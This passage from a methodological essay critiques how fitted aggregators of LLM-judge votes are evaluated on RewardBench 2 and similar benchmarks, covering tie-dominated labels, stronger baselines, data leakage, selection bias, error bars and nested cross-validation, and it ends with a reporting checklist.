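On Math, the fitted aggregator does much better with the votes than without them. On Factuality, it does only slightly better with them, since fitting lowers majority vote's error by 0.196 and ignoring the votes would lower it by 0.180. With only four votes per pair, the fitted aggregator's error on Factuality is 0.487, which is higher than it would be if the votes were ignored.

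The difference on Factuality is so small because the fitted aggregator picks almost as many wrong winners as right ones. Compared with calling a tie, each of its 149 correct winners improves the score by 1 and each of its 139 mistaken ones worsens it by 1, a net gain of 0.011 per pair over 937 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.025 to 0.046, so the gain could easily be chance.

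Dadkhahi and colleagues' fitted aggregator matches the distribution of the labels much more closely than majority vote does, but it still calls 69 per cent of the pairs ties when only 53 per cent are. The paper nevertheless describes the match as close. The aggregator's tie verdicts are right 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 53 per cent expected from calling ties at random.

The votes on Factuality contain information about which answer is better. In the 425 pairs where one answer was better and the majority vote produced a winner, that winner was the better answer 359 times. Malik and colleagues found that the same model picked the accurate answer out of four 67 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But half of the pairs instead test whether the judge treats two inaccurate answers as equally bad.

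The share of such pairs depends on how the benchmark was built. If each question has one accepted answer and *r* rejected ones, and every pair of rejected answers counts as a tie, the share of ties is

(*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1).

With one rejected answer per question, no pairs are ties; with three, half are; and with nine, 80 per cent are. The error from always predicting a tie therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.2, although the judge and the quality of the answers stay the same. An aggregator that learns this share has learned a property of the benchmark that may not hold for the comparisons an evaluator cares about.

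The same problem arises in testing automatic measures of translation quality. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposed scoring these measures by the share of translation pairs on which they agree with humans, with credit for correct ties. Most measures give continuous scores and almost never produce an exact tie, so the method also chooses a threshold and counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than that. In one of the tests, always calling a tie scored 0.534, while the best measure scored only 0.605.

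*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows how misleading such scores can be. It compared 26 measures on English-to-German translation, including some that deliberately lacked necessary information. Two of these gave every translation of a sentence the same score and so agreed with humans on 42.9 per cent of pairs. BLEU, a long-established measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, reached 43.1 per cent. Another of the deliberately limited measures, which used the translation but not the original sentence, ranked sixth at 51.7 per cent, close to the top score of 54.2 per cent.

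A similar control for an aggregator would predict the label from the lengths of the two answers, without any votes. If it predicted the label almost as well as the fitted aggregator, the judge's votes would add little.

### Rivals that see the same labels

Only one of the methods compared with the fitted aggregator used the calibration labels, so two further comparisons would help show whether the Davidson model itself is needed.

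Majority vote with a fitted tie threshold returns the leading answer if it is ahead by at least *k* votes, and otherwise returns a tie. With 12 votes, *k* can be any whole number from 1 to 13, where 13 always gives a tie. The evaluator can fit *k* without an optimiser by calculating the MAE on the calibration set for all 13 values and keeping the one with the lowest MAE.

The threshold rule would be a strong baseline. With the average parameters for Math, the Davidson model names a winner only when all 12 votes agree, as the threshold rule does with *k* = 12. With the average parameters for Chinese to English, the model gives the same verdicts as the rule with *k* = 2 on 89 of the 91 possible tallies. The other two tallies have 11 tie votes and one vote for one side.

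The two rules can differ more when tie votes carry information. With the average parameters for Ties, the model picks a winner at 10–0–2 but returns a tie at 10–1–1, where the lead is larger. No single threshold on the lead can do that. The extra parameters could help on such tallies, but averaged parameters can't show how often that happens in real fits.

The other missing comparison is with ordinary logistic regression, which predicts the three labels from the shares of votes for each answer. It has six fitted parameters, or three if the evaluator enters each item twice, swapping the answers the second time, so that the regression treats both answers alike. Standard software fits it quickly. The Davidson model is also a form of logistic regression, but it uses logarithms of the vote counts. If both had the same error, an evaluator could choose whichever was easier to run.

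A fitted aggregator's gain over a baseline can shrink considerably when the baseline also uses the labels. The lead that Liu and colleagues reported for JudgeMoE, for example, nearly halved in such a comparison. Errors in separating training and test data can also inflate a gain. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) re-examined studies of civil war prediction that had reported complex models to be far better than logistic regression. After they corrected such errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

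### How evaluation labels get into the fit

The most obvious error is to adjust a setting after looking at the evaluation results. Dadkhahi and colleagues did this in a small way that favoured competing methods. Two of those methods collected only two votes per pair. When one vote named a winner and the other was a tie, the researchers returned the winner because this gave better results.

Repeating the split 100 times doesn't prevent this. If each split uses 5 per cent of the items for calibration, each item is in the evaluation set in about 95 of the 100 splits. Choosing between two temperatures or two prompts by their average results therefore uses nearly every label.

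Related items cause a different kind of leak. The Math part of RewardBench 2 has 183 questions, and Dadkhahi and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 1,098 pairs that can be formed from the answers to those questions. If they split the pairs at random, about one test pair in five shares its question with a pair in the calibration set, and for Precise IF the share is 23 per cent. Pairs from one question often share an answer too, so a judge that misjudges the accepted answer may get three pairs wrong.

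This probably did little to help their aggregator, because three parameters applied to vote counts can't memorise a question, though an aggregator that also used the text of the answers could. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests written evaluation guidelines on RewardBench 2, avoids the problem by keeping each question entirely on one side of the split, with 100 questions from each of five subsets for development and the rest for testing.

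The leak can be much worse when a dataset contains each pair in both orders. The reversed copy has the opposite label, so a flexible aggregator trained on one copy can predict the label of the other. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu and colleagues keep both copies in the same set. An evaluator who enters each item twice for logistic regression also has to keep the copies together.

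### The price of choosing the best

Suppose ten aggregators all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent and an evaluator tests them on 50 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about seven points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score 71 per cent on average. Aggregators that use the same votes tend to be right and wrong on the same items, which reduces this overestimate. With a correlation of 0.8 between their measured accuracies, the best would still score about 65 per cent on average.

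Zhu and colleagues give a bound on how bad the chosen aggregator can be. Suppose the loss on each item lies between 0 and 1, and the evaluator picks the lowest average loss among *M* candidates on *n* validation items that played no part in fitting them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss of the chosen candidate ≤ true loss of the best candidate + 2√[ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*)].

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of *n* independent items is likely to be from its true value. Applying it to all *M* candidates at once shows that, with the stated probability, every measured loss is within ε of the true one, where ε is the square root above. The chosen candidate's true loss is then at most ε above its measured loss. That measured loss is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most ε above the best candidate's true loss. The chosen candidate's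 true loss is therefore at most 2ε above the best candidate's true loss.

With 42 candidates, 100 validation items and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.39. For MAE, where the error on a single item can reach 2, it doubles to 0.77. The bound is far too loose to certify a real aggregator, but it shows that the size of the validation set matters more than the number of candidates. Cutting the candidates from 42 to two lowers the term only from 0.39 to 0.30, whereas quadrupling the validation items halves it.

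The actual cost in Zhu and colleagues' tests was much smaller. They compared choosing the order and number of judges on validation labels with choosing them on the test labels themselves, which no one could do in practice. The mean squared error of the pattern table was:

| Benchmark | Chosen on validation labels | Chosen on test labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| LLMBar | 0.203 | 0.194 |
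| SummEval | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Arena100K | 0.233 | 0.227 |

Part of each gap is luck on the test items, and part may be a better choice. On Arena100K, the gap of 0.006 is several times the difference between the pattern table and the simple aggregators, so a researcher who chose one method using test labels and the other using validation labels could easily reverse their order.

Such a choice can also favour the baseline. In their main comparison with single judges, Liu and colleagues tested JudgeMoE against the strongest judge in each test condition. An evaluator can't identify that judge in advance, so the comparison is stricter than a practical one would be.

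### A hundred splits of the same thousand items

Dadkhahi and colleagues draw error bars of 1.96 standard errors around the average of their 100 splits. These bars show how precisely the 100 splits estimate the average over all possible splits of these items. They don't show how much the result would change with new items, because any two evaluation sets share about 95 per cent of their items.

The difference between variation across splits and sampling error is easy to calculate for majority vote on Factuality, because nothing is fitted and only the choice of evaluation items varies. The absolute error has a standard deviation of 0.61 per pair. An interval for the mean absolute error calculated from 100 splits would be about 0.647 ± 0.001. An interval based on the sampling error for 1,000 independent pairs is 0.647 ± 0.038, which is 44 times as wide. More splits would narrow the first interval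 further without adding any items.

Even the wider interval assumes that the pairs are independent. Math has about 5.5 pairs per question. If the errors of pairs from the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 430 independent ones.

Dadkhahi and colleagues used a better method for their claims of statistical significance. Within each split, they compared two aggregators item by item and randomly swapped their results to see how large a difference chance could produce. This accounts for variation between items, but still not for pairs that share a question.

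A bootstrap over questions gives a confidence interval for the difference in MAE between two aggregators. The evaluator draws as many questions as the evaluation set contains, with repeats allowed, keeps all the pairs from each one, and recalculates the difference. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the interval. This interval treats the fit as fixed. To include the uncertainty of the fit, the evaluator also has to resample the calibration questions and refit each time.

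### Dividing the labels

With a few hundred labels, an evaluator can use separate sets for fitting, choosing and testing, and the test set usually needs the most labels. On Factuality, the difference in absolute error between the fitted aggregator and always calling a tie has a standard deviation of 0.55 per item. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 0.1 in four tests out of five takes about 240 independent items, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 950. An evaluator with 400 labels could therefore fit on 80, choose among a few aggregators on another 80 and test on the remaining 240.

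Another approach is to choose an aggregator and test it on the same items, then widen the interval to allow for the choice. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a method that stays valid however the evaluator made the choice. It estimates the whole distribution of a performance measure, with a margin of error. Their formulas imply that, for one candidate picked from ten at 95 per cent confidence, reusing all the items gives a narrower margin than splitting them only if the split would leave less than about 40 per cent for the test.

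With only a hundred labels, a separate test set would be too small, and nested cross-validation makes better use of them. It works as follows:

1. Divide the 100 items into five groups of 20, keeping related items together.
2. Set one group aside. Use ordinary cross-validation on the other 80 items to choose among the aggregators, for example the threshold rule, logistic regression and the Davidson model.
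3. Refit the chosen aggregator on all 80 items and record its errors on the 20 that were set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, then average the 100 recorded errors.
5. Apply the same choosing and fitting procedure to all 100 items to get the aggregator for actual use.

Because the five rounds may choose different aggregators, the average measures how well the whole procedure works with 80 labels, not the accuracy of any one aggregator. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that nesting can't correct for wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or related items on both sides of the outer split.

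Without the outer loop, the error estimate can be too optimistic. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright, 2025) tested two kinds of regression model on 13 datasets. When ordinary cross-validation chose the settings, its error estimate was 12.3 per cent below the error on new data for one kind and 10.3 per cent below for the other. With an outer loop, the estimates were 5.8 and 0.2 per cent above the error on new data. But the method with the outer loop also penalised unstable models, so the loop may not explain all of the improvement.

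Choosing the best of several options and reporting its score on the same data biases the estimate, and the bias grows with the number of options tried. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) summarises research that found the bias is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Nested cross-validation removes it but makes the estimate more variable. If absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, a mean absolute error computed from 100 items has a standard error of at least 0.06.

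Nested cross-validation may be less necessary when choosing among only a few settings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried ten settings for predicting, from two language models' internal activity, whether their answers were correct. Nested cross-validation gave scores of 0.905 and 0.788, compared with 0.910 and 0.761 for ordinary cross-validation. This is weak evidence, because the ordinary version used one fixed setting instead of the best of the ten, and scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between groups.

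The strictest protection is to leave some of the labels unused until the final test. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used 2,121 of its 4,242 people for all development and initial results, including nested cross-validation. The researchers plan to run the final procedure once on the other half, after reviewers have commented and every decision is fixed.

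### What to report

Kapoor and Narayanan found that none of the errors in the civil war studies could have been caught by reading the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a standard sheet explaining why their test data are independent of the fit. For a fitted aggregator, a useful report would include:

1. The number of items with each label in the calibration and evaluation sets, and how the ties arose. Li's nearly perfect results, which probably came from labels that were almost all the same, would have been easy to check with such a count.

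2. The error of the best constant verdict, majority vote, the threshold rule and logistic regression, with the same calibration labels for every method that uses them.

3. Log loss or DRPS as well as accuracy or MAE, if anyone will use the probabilities. A forecast that always gives the label shares has a log loss of 1.04 on Math and 0.79 on Ties. An aggregator with a higher loss than that has worse probabilities than one that ignores the votes, even if its verdicts are more accurate.

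4. An interval for the difference between methods that reflects variation between items, with the number of separate questions or documents. The report should also explain any missing items. With 50 of 1,000 Factuality pairs used for calibration, 950 should remain, but Dadkhahi and colleagues' verdict counts cover only 937.

5. Separate results for pairs with and without a winner, for each model that wrote the answers and for any group that matters to the user, with the number of items in each. A single MAE would hide a trade-off like the one on Factuality between finding ties and finding winners.

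6. Every aggregator, prompt and setting that the evaluator tried, and which labels decided between them.
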